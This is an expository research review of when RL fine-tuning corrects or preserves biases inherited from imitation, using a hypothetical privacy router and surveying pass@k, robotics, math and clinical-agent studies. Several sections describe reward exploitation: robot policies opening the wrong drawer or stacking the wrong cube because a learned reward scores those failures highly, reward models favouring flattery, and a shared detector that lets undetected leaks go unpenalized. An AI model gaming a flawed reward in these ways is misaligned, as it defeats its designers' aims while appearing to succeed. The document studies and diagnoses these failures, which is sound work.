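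Restarting from the clone lowered the chance of taking off. One long run took off for nine of ten random seeds. When the researchers split the same budget into two, four or eight separate runs, at least one run took off for only seven, five and three seeds, respectively. This fits the curve's exponent of 1.5. With an exponent of 1, two half-length runs would together have the same chance as one full run. An exponent above 1 means that a success contributes more when it follows others, presumably because the policy has already started to change, and restarting from the clone discards that change.

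For the same reason, practising on fewer problems can help. With groups of 4 and the total number of groups held fixed, six of ten runs learned the better action when each problem appeared once, and all ten did when each appeared 32 or 64 times. The count predicted about six in every case because it is calculated from the clone's initial success rate and leaves out the faster improvement on problems that the model sees repeatedly.

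The threshold of 35 depends on the training recipe, to which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried twelve changes. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, and a strong KL penalty or the usual division by the standard deviation required about one and a half times as many. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters, but all of these models are tiny by current standards. The world is also synthetic, with a vocabulary of 108 tokens, and the researchers did not test PPO. They wanted to try OLMo-3-7B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, but couldn't fine-tune it on the game because it won only 60% of games in the normal world, mostly due to invalid replies.

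### The same count for the router

Applying the borrowed threshold of 35 to the router can illustrate the scale of the problem. Suppose the cloned router has some small probability of sending out the address in the clinic question, and an attempt passes if and only if it sends the address.

| Probability of sending out the address | Groups of 8 with at least one pass | Groups needed for 35 successful ones | Attempts |
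|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 61 | 490 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 450 | 3,600 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 4,400 | 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 44,000 | 350,000 |

At 1%, this is a modest training run. At 0.01%, the 44,000 groups needed may well exceed the budget, and the router would then keep making its mistake even though the judge would have rewarded the correction.

The assumption that the action always earns the reward is optimistic. If the router also has to get the other 19 chunks right, each with probability 0.9, only about 14% of the attempts that send out the address will pass. If the router sends out the address in 1% of attempts, the number of groups then rises from 450 to about 3,300. If only one document in 20 contains such a question, the number rises by another factor of 20.

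Transfer between exceptions could work in the opposite direction. Some answers need private details, such as an address to work out a distance or a birth date to work out a dosage. If the router represents these two cases similarly, successes on one might help with the other, as they did across the nine rules. Otherwise, each may need its own 35 successful groups.

### Sharpening or new abilities

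Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a language model to solve new problems or only *sharpens* it, making it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for sharpening. On mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models did better than their starting models with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In a separate run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

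Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model gave high probabilities to the trained model's solutions. This suggests that the starting model could already produce them, although the check covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat its own starting model at every number of attempts they tested.

Many of the crossings may be statistical noise. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. All four appeared to cross, but only one passed the statistical test for a crossing, and none of the nine passed after a correction for multiple tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the comparison, because starting models tend to write longer solutions and reach the limit more often. One model, tested on the same 1,000 problems, showed no crossing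 at a limit of 8,000 tokens but a statistically supported one at 32,000.

Some crossings remained in a cleaner test with 1,060 new competition problems and the longer limit. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models gained 8 and 11 points at one attempt but lost about 2 points at 128 attempts. The results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models.

The losses came from a small minority of problems. Each of the 1.5-billion-parameter models had 33 problems that the starting model solved at least once in 128 attempts and the trained model never solved. When Yang removed these problems, the crossings disappeared. The trained model usually settled on one wrong answer to them, often the starting model's own most common mistake. Luck or detail can matter a lot. The starting model solved two problems in 14 of 128 attempts each, but after training, the model solved one 105 times and the other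 0 times. That starting success rate of 11% is far above the rates at which the hammer went undiscovered, so good initial coverage doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will keep a correct answer.

Two other replies also trace the damage to particular problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes it to problems the starting model could solve only with repeated attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) proves that, in a model where problems share a set of specialized strategies, any update that raises average pass@1 must lower success on some problem. This happens because making one strategy more likely takes probability from another that some problem needs.

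The strongest evidence for new abilities comes from problems the starting model never solves. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used Manufactoria, a puzzle in which a program must sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions had to be written in a programming language invented for the study, so the model could not have seen any during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a model with 4 billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and training it with GRPO on a pass-or-fail reward made no progress.

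Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. The reward was the fraction of test cases that a program passed. This gave the model something to learn from, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with almost no program passing every test.
2. The reward switched to 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed. The success rate then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

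The long flat stretch makes sense if successes have to accumulate. Each step used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, so 450 steps make about 346,000 attempts. Even a success rate of 0.01%, which would look like zero on a training chart, would yield about 35 successes. Sun and colleagues did not count successful groups, and there is no reason to expect the same threshold for their model. But partial credit plausibly helped by making full successes likely enough to occur within the training budget.

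On a harder family of puzzles, the method's success rate stayed at zero throughout. In another set of programming tasks, which simulate bouncing balls, the trained model solved 60% to 70% of some problems that combined skills it had learned separately. Its success rate stayed near zero on problems that required a different kind of solution.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Because softmax probabilities are never exactly zero, one can always describe learning as sharpening. But for someone who can make only 128 attempts, going from one success in a million to one in two is a new ability. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from their game, where the same algorithm suppressed the switch below the threshold and spread it to every rule above the threshold.

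Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained small models on synthetic arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved pass@1 on problems of that length but not pass@128, which was already close to its maximum. When they instead used reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on those problems and on longer ones. In another experiment, they varied the share of pretraining data made up of simple problems set in an unfamiliar context. Reinforcement learning extended the models' skills to that context when the share was 1%, but not when it was 0% or 0.1%.

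Evidence from tool-using agents is more limited. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 100 questions that require one search to find out what to search for next. With 64 attempts per question, the model solved 77 before training and 81 after GRPO, gaining five questions and losing one. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. A copy trained to imitate 200 constructed examples solved 73. The difference between the two trained models is more convincing, because the GRPO model solved nine questions that the imitator missed, and the imitator solved only one that the GRPO model missed.

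Imitation can narrow or widen the range of problems a model solves, depending on the examples. It widened the range in one of Yang's experiments, where supervised training on 1,405 correct solutions left a model ahead of its starting point at every number of attempts up to 4,096. At 4,096 attempts, it solved 24 more of 3,000 problems. Four GRPO runs from the same starting model solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the starting model, though these deficits are small enough to be chance. At a single attempt, supervised training gained about 12 points, compared with 23 for one of the GRPO runs.

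A few well-chosen examples may be enough to make reinforcement learning productive. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems and then applied GRPO, repeating the cycle three times. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone changed it by −0.5. The new solutions came from the stronger model, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning can find them by itself.

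Sun and colleagues needed no such teacher, but they needed a partial score that rises as the model approaches a full solution, and a router's designers may not have one. The graded part of the Privacy-R1 reward is its penalty for leaks, which favours keeping the address local on the clinic question. Training on this penalty first would strengthen the rule and make the exception rarer.

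## Which inherited biases the reward can detect

The router can unlearn the clinic mistake only because the judge passes the answer when the router sends out the address. If both routings earned the same score, training would not shift the router toward either one, even if it sent out the address in half of its attempts.

The best behaviour, from which an inherited bias departs, is whatever serves the designers' aims, and the reward measures those only in part. If c is the better behaviour and b the biased one, the reward can detect the bias when

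$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid c]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid b]>0$$

where the averages run over the tasks used in fine-tuning. A bias that costs reward only on other tasks goes undetected.

### Five kinds of bias

| Bias | Example in the router | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in some region | The rule keeps an address local even when the user asks which clinic is closer | The judge rejects the wrong distance |
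| Missing behaviour | The router could also delete the private details from a chunk and send the rest, but the rule never does this | Better answers with no extra leak, if the router ever tries it |
| Excessive certainty | Every birth date has the label "local", so the router keeps birth dates local with probability 0.9999, even when a dosage depends on one | A rare attempt that sends one out and passes |
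| Reliance on a cue | Most training documents are letters with an address at the top, so the router keeps the first chunk local whatever it contains | Documents that open with something harmless |
| Arbitrary preference | Both models handle a harmless chunk equally well, and the rule always sends such chunks out | Nothing, unless the reward includes the price of remote calls |

One mistake can fall under several of these headings. An arbitrary preference counts as a bias only if someone cares about a difference that the reward does not measure.

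The reward does not directly penalize excessive certainty. Suppose that keeping a birth date local passes 80% of the time and sending it out passes 60%, and that the router can't tell which will work on a given document. If it keeps the date local with probability p, its expected reward is 0.6 + 0.2p, which is highest at p = 1. Reinforcement learning therefore also pushes the router towards certainty. That certainty is harmful when the router could tell the documents apart but never tries the alternative.

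An imitator can lack a behaviour that its demonstrator shows. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained three small language models to imitate a larger one on WebShop, a simulated online store. The larger model bought a suitable item in 53.1% of attempts. The small models' success rates fell from between 24.3% and 43.1% before imitation to between 15.0% and 19.1% after it, because they kept searching until they ran out of turns. A reward for buying the right item would expose this fault immediately, though Zeng and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning on WebShop.

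### The argument that fine-tuning will remove a bias

The argument has three premises:

1. The reward scores the biased behaviour lower than a better one.
2. The policy sometimes tries the better behaviour.
3. The better behaviour gains more from training than easier alternatives do.

If these premises hold for long enough, and no strong KL penalty keeps the policy close to its reference, the better behaviour should take over. The third premise is necessary because behaviours share a fixed total probability, so learning an easier improvement can make a larger one less likely.

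Over-caution in Privacy-R1 seems to meet all three conditions. The clones occasionally broke the rule before PPO training, and PPO made them less cautious and improved their answers.

The key-and-hammer game is a counterexample to the second premise because clones that very rarely switched to the better tool didn't learn to switch within the standard budget.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) give a counterexample to the third premise in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small language models from scratch on mathematical text and on worked solutions from several datasets, each with a recognizable format. They then trained the models with PPO, rewarding correct answers to school-level word problems. In nearly every run, the model soon wrote almost all its solutions in one format, usually the one that had been most accurate at the start.

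Two of their models, each with 150 million parameters, differed only in how many times the pretraining data repeated OpenMathInstruct1, a dataset of solutions written as code. With four repetitions, 62% of the model's initial solutions used the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% used the format of TinyGSM, another dataset of code solutions. The TinyGSM format was more accurate in both models. PPO moved the first model to that format within one pass over the training problems. With eight repetitions, the initial shares were similar, but PPO settled on the OpenMathInstruct1 format. This model ended with lower accuracy than the first, and its accuracy fell further towards the end of training.

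Zhao and colleagues call this a failure of fine-tuning but don't establish its cause. The two-action model from the discussion of coverage can't produce it, because if each format had a fixed accuracy, the exact gradient would always favour the more accurate one. But accuracy within a format can change during training, and a format with twice as many attempts gets more practice, so the common format may have improved faster and overtaken the other. Models that had seen more repetitions of TinyGSM in pretraining also gained more from PPO, which fits this explanation, though Zhao and colleagues did not test it directly.

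The preferred format also depended on the model's size. A one-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same mixture as one of the small models moved to solutions in ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. These formats came from pretraining, not a separate cloning stage, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about warm starts.

### Cues that keep working

A cloned policy can choose the right action for the wrong reason. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on instead of when a pedestrian appears. Its error on recorded driving is low, but when it drives by itself, the light stays off because nobody has braked, so the network doesn't brake.

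More information can therefore make a clone worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving experiment in which a policy that also received the car's recent positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that didn't, but averaged 6.5 collisions compared with 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* describes the most common version of this problem, in which a policy infers its previous action from past observations and repeats it.

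 To discourage this, *Fighting Copycat Agents* (2020) trains the policy against a second network that tries to recover the misleading cue.

A reward can expose such a cue if relying on it changes the outcome. de Haan and colleagues trained a single policy that could act on any subset of its inputs, ran it with different subsets, and used linear regression to estimate which inputs raised the total reward. On two simulated control tasks, tens of episodes were enough to bring performance close to that of a policy without the misleading input, although each episode supplied only one number. The researchers had added the cue themselves. Their method also searched directly over inputs, and an ordinary policy gradient may need many more episodes to use the same information.

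The reward can detect reliance on a cue only if the cue fails during fine-tuning. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may locate the cup by looking at the bowl, and reinforcement learning would still give it full reward as long as the two stay together. Similarly, a router that always keeps the first chunk local loses no reward if every fine-tuning document is a letter with an address at the top.

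Designers who know which cue a model relies on can deliberately make that cue unreliable during training. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) gives a language model misleading suggestions along with its questions, rewards correct answers, and adds a penalty for following a wrong suggestion.

Zeng and colleagues may have run into an unknown cue of this kind. They applied 300 steps of GRPO to a 4-billion-parameter model on customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer, starting from three versions of the model:

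| Starting policy | Held-out success before GRPO | Result of GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.8% | Baseline for the other two |
| Clone of a larger model's solutions | 53.3% | Higher training reward than the baseline, but about the same held-out success |
| Model trained on critiques of its own mistakes | 60.3% | About 5 points above both others on held-out tasks |

Zeng and colleagues hypothesize that cloning taught the model patterns specific to the training tasks, and that GRPO amplified them because it used the same tasks. The critique-trained model had also seen those tasks, so the overlap alone can't explain the difference. Cloning on half of the training tasks and applying GRPO to the other half would test the hypothesis more directly. The comparison also covers only one model.

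### Failures that score like successes

Even when a bias affects the outcome, the reward may score that outcome too generously. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) started with a supervised robot policy that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. It succeeded in 17.2% of attempts, and in another 14.1% it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. They fine-tuned this policy with PPO under several rewards, including Robometer, a model that scores camera images of an attempt against the instruction. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

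| Reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's own measure of task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another image-based model | +5.9 | +11.6 |

A developer who looked only at the success rate would conclude that all three rewards worked. Robometer also passes a common accuracy check, scoring a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. But when the comparison includes only wrong-drawer failures, that rate is 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

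Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61, and all attempts together 0.32. The remaining failures, in which the robot made little progress, must therefore have averaged about 0.18. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy reweights each trajectory τ of the starting policy according to its reward:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau)\propto\pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

If every attempt received the average score for its type, β = 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. Both become more likely because the low-scoring failures become less likely. The wrong drawer scores slightly below the right one, so the first premise holds in a narrow sense, but the bias still grows. Only much stronger optimization would make that small difference decisive.

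The first premise is false in a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block with a similar cube nearby. In one arrangement, Robometer gave an average score of 0.67 to stacks of the wrong cube and 0.55 to stacks of the right one. Luo and colleagues predicted before training that wrong stacks would increase, and wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements they predicted no increase, and wrong stacks disappeared.

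Luo and colleagues used this explanation to design a check that developers can run before fine-tuning. Developers run the starting policy, sort its attempts by outcome, and compare the average reward for a particular failure with the average for the attempts it could replace. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance. The check needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. For the router, a developer could collect answers that name the wrong clinic and see whether the judge scores them above the average attempt.

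They also repaired the reward. After each simulated attempt, they put the objects that the instruction didn't mention back in their original places, rendered the images again, and had Robometer score the new images. Opening the wrong drawer then earned little reward. Success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9. On a physical robot, policies trained with the original Robometer reward opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 10.8% with the repaired reward.

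Reward models for text have similar weaknesses. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found biases related to length, flattery, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models. A cloned habit of writing long or overconfident answers could therefore earn extra reward.

### Equal scores, different habits

When two behaviours earn the same reward, the starting policy may decide which one survives. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EASE-KV*, studied a language model that answers questions using stored memories of earlier conversations. A separate policy gives each memory a setting between −4 and +4, which weakens or strengthens its influence on the answer. Reinforcement learning from two starting points led to similar accuracy but very different settings:

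| Start | Test accuracy | Most common settings |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start that favours 0 | 75.5% | 0 for 85% of choices, +2 for 14% |
| No such preference | 73.5% | −4 for 81% of choices |

The two policies may be more alike than they look. A setting b multiplies a memory's weight by e^b before the model rescales all the weights to add up to one, so the settings affect the relative weight of two memories only through the difference between them. Leaving most memories at 0 and raising a few to +2 could therefore resemble lowering most to −4 and sparing a few. The policies would then differ mainly in how much influence the memories have relative to the user's question, which could matter on questions unlike those in the test.

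This evidence about inherited preferences is only suggestive. Lu and colleagues don't say that the warm start came from cloning labels, and they can't confirm that both runs used identical training settings. The reward may also have included penalties on the settings themselves. They report no significance test for the two-point difference in accuracy. They do show that a right-or-wrong reward separated the sampled attempts in only 53.0% of groups, which is a reason it might leave such preferences unchanged.

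Fine-tuning can even strengthen a preference that seems irrelevant. One of Zhao and colleagues' models, pretrained only on TinyGSM, at first used both single and double quotation marks around the descriptions in its programs. During PPO it came to use only one kind, though neither affects the answer. PPO reinforces everything in a successful attempt, including the punctuation, so chance alone may have produced the preference. The preferred marks may also have appeared more often in better solutions.

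### When the labels and the reward share a detector

The hardest bias to remove comes from an error shared by the labels and the reward. Suppose the privacy rule and the leak penalty use the same program to detect private details. A user mentions three details that the program detects, and her treatment for depression, which it misses. The rule labels the chunk about her treatment "remote", so the cloned router learns to send it out.

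During fine-tuning, sending that chunk adds nothing to the measured leak. With a complete list of four details, the Privacy-R1 penalty for sending this one alone would be 5 × (1/4)², or 0.31. If sending it raises the chance of a good answer by 0.1, the measured reward rises by 0.1, so PPO would strengthen the mistake. A reward based on the complete list would instead fall by 0.21. If sending it doesn't affect the answer, sending and withholding it earn the same measured reward, and the cloned habit can remain.

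More attempts don't help, because two routers that differ only in where they send this chunk always have the same measured leak. Better exploration doesn't help either, because the router earns no extra reward when it tries keeping the chunk local. A test that uses the same program will also measure no leak.

The opposite error can persist too. If the program wrongly flags a public figure's name as private, the labels keep the name local and the reward penalizes sending it out. The judge partly offsets this, because it may reject answers produced without a name they needed.

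A second detector helps if it makes different errors from the first. If two detectors each miss 10% of private details, and their misses are independent, both would miss 1% of the details. Detectors that look for the same categories, such as names and addresses, will probably have many more misses in common.

Privacy-R1 has at least part of this problem. Its leak penalty counts only the personal details on a list for each query, and Hui and colleagues don't say how they identified personal data for the cloning labels. If they used the same list, which would be the obvious choice, the labels and the reward share every omission. Even if the labels came from elsewhere, the router incurs no leak penalty for revealing a detail that isn't on the list.

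In *PAPILLON*, Siyan, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) made the list of sensitive details for PUPA's real user queries by having GPT-4o-mini black out those details and then recovering the missing text, mostly by pattern matching. They chose types of conversation in which people disclose personal data explicitly, and they acknowledge that medical conditions and sexual preferences are harder to extract. When people checked the leakage scores, the majority agreed with them in 86% of cases. But the checkers had the list alongside each prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence that the list was complete.

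The details inserted in Med-PCD are names, dates, addresses, record numbers, insurance details and similar items, but not symptoms or diagnoses, which the instructions prohibited changing. If the leak penalty counts only inserted details, the router receives no penalty for sending out a diagnosis. That is often the right choice, since a medical question may be unanswerable without it. But the router would also receive no penalty for sending an unrelated condition that the patient happens to mention, and the reported leakage rates would not include it.

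A policy and its reward can also have the same blind spot even if they don't use the same detector. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in reward models' values to the language models they were built from. If a developer builds both the policy and the reward model from the same language model, the two could have the same bias, and outputs that show it would then tend to get higher rewards.

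*Need to Know* (Huang, Cao and Yang, 2026) proposes a reward based on what each task requires. A peanut allergy should reach the remote model if the user wants ideas for snacks, but not if she wants a Python script for renaming files. The paper's data marks the passages that each task needs and the sensitive passages that it doesn't. A rewritten query gets −1 if it reveals any unneeded sensitive passage. Otherwise, its reward grows with the share of needed passages it keeps, minus a deduction for excessive length. A reward like this could detect both the address that the privacy rule wrongly withholds and the depression treatment that a list of names and numbers would miss.

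The reward still depends on the annotations. For the synthetic general-purpose queries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote each query around chosen passages, GPT-4o independently identified those passages, and Huang and colleagues kept only the queries on which the two models agreed. This should remove errors that only one model makes, but not errors common to both. They also use the same two measures of text similarity to detect leaks in training and in testing, so a paraphrase that evades both measures would not be penalized in training or counted as a leak in the results.

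## What fine-tuning corrects and what it leaves in place

Fine-tuning doesn't always remove an error that the reward can detect. In two experiments from November 2026, researchers trained a language model on flawed examples and then applied GRPO or a variant of it. Reinforcement learning made up for almost any damage to the labels in one experiment, but in the other it failed to make up for a behaviour missing from the labels, even though the model already produced that behaviour occasionally.

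### Wrong arithmetic in the labels

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, put deliberate mistakes into worked solutions to GSM8K word problems. To find realistic mistakes, they first ran GRPO briefly on OLMo-2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, and sorted 601 of its wrong solutions by hand. Six types of mistake accounted for 94% of them: arithmetic slips, invented numbers, wrong operations, numbers in the wrong place, extra steps and missing steps.

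A script then put one mistake into a correct solution and recalculated the later steps. For example, it might change 6 × 2 = 12 to 8 × 2 = 16 and carry the 16 through to a wrong answer. Misra and colleagues varied the type of mistake (six types), its position (the first or last equation), the share of corrupted solutions (ten levels, from 10% to 100%), and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. These combinations gave 360 corrupted training sets, in addition to one uncorrupted set.

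For each of the 361 sets, they trained a fresh copy of the model by cloning and then applied GRPO, with 40,000 groups of eight attempts. GRPO used the original problems and their correct answers. The table gives the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

| Supervised stage | Accuracy before GRPO | Accuracy after GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct full solutions | 43.61% | 60.71% |
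| Full solutions, all corrupted (average) | 13.80% | About 60% |
| Eight short examples with correct sums | Not reported | 60.93% |
| Eight short examples with wrong sums | Not reported | 69.30% |
| None | Not reported | 35.00% |

At every level of corruption, the average after GRPO was within 0.5 points of the result for correct solutions. The worst of the 360 corrupted starts finished only 1.83 points below that result.

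Before GRPO, one clone had an accuracy of about 0.04%, 43.57 points below the clone of correct solutions. It had probably learned from correct working followed by a wrong final answer, since that combination reduced accuracy the most on average. Such a clone may already have the right result in its working and only need to learn to copy it into the last line. If it succeeded once in 5,000 attempts and never improved, the 320,000 attempts in the GRPO stage would still have included about 64 successes.

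### Form and function

The eight short examples contain hardly any mathematics. In one, the problem is 655 + 115, and a single line of working leads to the stated answer, 26. A model can learn from this only where to put its reasoning and how to mark its final answer. Misra and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage teaches *form*, the layout of a solution, and that the model finds the *function*, reasoning that leads to correct answers, during reinforcement learning.

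The low score without a supervised stage partly reflects the accuracy measure. The checker accepts only answers in the exact format, and the model trained with GRPO alone formatted its solutions poorly. With 32 attempts per problem instead of two, it solved 80.1% of problems, and models with other starting points scored less than 10 points higher. It could evidently produce acceptable solutions to most problems, but not reliably.

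The short examples did better than correct full solutions, and layout can't explain the difference because both teach the same layout. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions narrowed the range of approaches the model tried during GRPO. With a batch size of four and four passes over the data, training on the eight short examples updated the weights eight times, while training on the 6,913 full solutions updated them 6,913 times. Eight updates are unlikely to have moved the model far from what it had learned in pretraining.

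The 69.30% figure needs some caution, because eight examples with correct sums led to only 60.93%. There is no obvious reason for wrong sums to work better, so the 8-point gap suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The evidence for the broader advantage of short examples is stronger. Misra and colleagues tested sets of 8 to 256 short examples, in correct and wrong versions, and nearly all of these sets led to better results than every one of the 361 sets of full solutions.

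Accuracy before GRPO had almost no correlation with accuracy afterwards. The coefficient ranged from −0.06 to 0.00, depending on how many attempts per problem the researchers counted. Nearly all the clones of full solutions ended at about 60%, which left little difference to predict. Their labels also shared one layout, and the correlation might be much stronger across sets of labels with different layouts.

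Form can include reasoning habits as well as layout. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on solutions that used helpful habits, such as checking a result and going back after a dead end, but reached wrong answers. After reinforcement learning, it performed as well as a model that had learned from correct solutions with the same habits.

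### Emergencies missing from the labels

Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a 4-billion-parameter medical language model on simulated patients with chest or abdominal pain. Each patient has a hidden level of risk (none, moderate or high) and 18 possible findings, such as low blood pressure. The agent can ask about one finding at a time, and must eventually choose one of five actions, including emergency treatment. Its reward is

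$$R = U(\text{risk},\text{action}) - 0.03\,n$$

where n is the number of questions and U is a table of values that the researchers wrote. For one high-risk patient, the best procedure asks four questions and then starts emergency treatment, for a reward of 0.83. Asking one question and admitting the patient to hospital earns 0.17.

Murphy and Saenz know every probability in the simulator, so they can compute the best procedure exactly. They measure coverage by *support*, the share of patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts earns a reward within 0.03 of the best procedure's.

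The supervised examples followed the best procedure, but Murphy and Saenz removed high-risk patients from them. When they removed all of these patients, the clone never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had nothing to reward. When they kept 30% of them, the clone chose emergency treatment in 21% of samples. Its support on high-risk patients was 1.00, but its average reward on them was −0.285, so its typical attempt was poor.

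They tried to repair the second clone with two variants of GRPO. One adds credit for informative questions:

$$R_{\text{train}} = R + 0.2\sum_t\left(H_{t-1}-H_t\right)$$

H_t measures uncertainty about the risk level after t questions. It is the entropy of the agent's possible beliefs about that level, which Murphy and Saenz compute from the simulator's probabilities. A question that lowers H_t by 0.33 adds 0.066 to the reward, about twice the penalty for asking it. The other variant trains questioning and acting in separate phases. The first phase rewards gathering evidence that identifies the risk, and the second rewards the value of the chosen action.

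The table gives results on 200 new patients, 14 of them high-risk, using the original reward R.

| Policy | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk | Support, high-risk | Support, no risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone with 30% of high-risk examples | 0.337 | −0.285 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 3.0 |
| After GRPO with credit for questions | 0.236 | 0.092 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
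| After GRPO with separate phases | 0.292 | 0.040 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4.3 |

Both variants raised the average reward on high-risk patients but made the best procedure rarer. This can happen when an agent replaces disastrous choices with mediocre ones, such as admitting the patient after a single question. The agent that received credit for questions fits this pattern, since it asked high-risk patients only 1.4 questions on average. The other agent asked too many questions, even when patients had nothing seriously wrong.

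These figures come from only 14 high-risk patients, so support of 0.14 means 2 patients and 0.36 means 5. Murphy and Saenz ran each variant with a single random seed and didn't try to repair the clone with plain GRPO. Both variants lowered average R across all patients, so some of the damage may come from training on a modified reward.

### Questions that fine-tuning removed

In a second task, the agent reviews prescription renewal requests and can ask about matters such as kidney function and side effects. The supervised examples for this task covered high-risk patients well, and Murphy and Saenz also tested plain GRPO.

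| Policy | Average reward, all patients | Average reward, high-risk | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.386 | 0.151 | 2.2 |
| After the supervised stage | 0.318 | 0.195 | 2.8 |
| After plain GRPO | 0.431 | 0.032 | 1.3 |
| After GRPO with credit for questions | 0.415 | 0.043 | 1.6 |

The clone had learned to question patients carefully, and plain GRPO cut the number of questions by more than half. The average reward rose by 0.113, of which 0.045 came directly from asking 1.5 fewer questions. The rest must have come from better final decisions for ordinary patients. High-risk patients did much worse, but they were only 7 of the 60 in the test, so their losses lowered the overall average by 0.019.

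The credit for questions delayed this decline but did not prevent it. At an early checkpoint, the agent with credit still earned 0.205 on high-risk patients, while the plain GRPO agent had fallen to −0.007. Support on high-risk patients stayed at 1.00 in both final policies, because one good attempt in 12 was enough to count as support. These runs also used one seed each.

The original model showed a similar tendency without any supervised stage. Murphy and Saenz applied plain GRPO to it on the chest and abdominal pain task with three seeds. Average reward rose from 0.251 to 0.285, while the number of questions fell from 2.5 to 1.8. With credit for questions, reward reached 0.313, and support on moderate-risk patients was 0.67 instead of 0.38. The evidence of benefit is stronger for the 35 moderate-risk patients, since the test set had only two high-risk patients.

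### Why one error disappeared and the other didn't

The two experiments used different models and tasks, but several differences between them favour repair in mathematics.

| | Wrong arithmetic | Missing emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Ability before the supervised stage | Solved 22% of problems at the first attempt | Near-best result in at least one of 12 attempts for 35% of patients |
| Where the error lowers the reward | On almost any problem | Mainly on high-risk patients, about 7% of the test set |
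| Easier alternative | None, because a wrong answer earns nothing | A moderate action that suits many common cases |
| Attempts during GRPO | 320,000 | About 1,900, judging from the training settings |

OLMo-2-1B had already learned a good deal of arithmetic, and the wrong labels seem to have suppressed that knowledge more than erased it. The medical model's pretraining also covered medicine, but medical knowledge alone isn't enough to infer the simulator's penalty for each question or the value it assigns to each action. The agent had to learn this balance from the supervised examples or the reward.

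The arithmetic mistakes also affected the whole task, so a success on one problem could help with many others. In the medical task, common cases could improve without any progress on emergencies. The training settings imply about 240 groups in total. If 7% of the training patients were high-risk, as in the test set, about 17 groups included a high-risk patient. That is fewer than the 35 successful groups needed for a 50% chance of learning in the key-and-hammer game, though the threshold could be quite different for the medical task.

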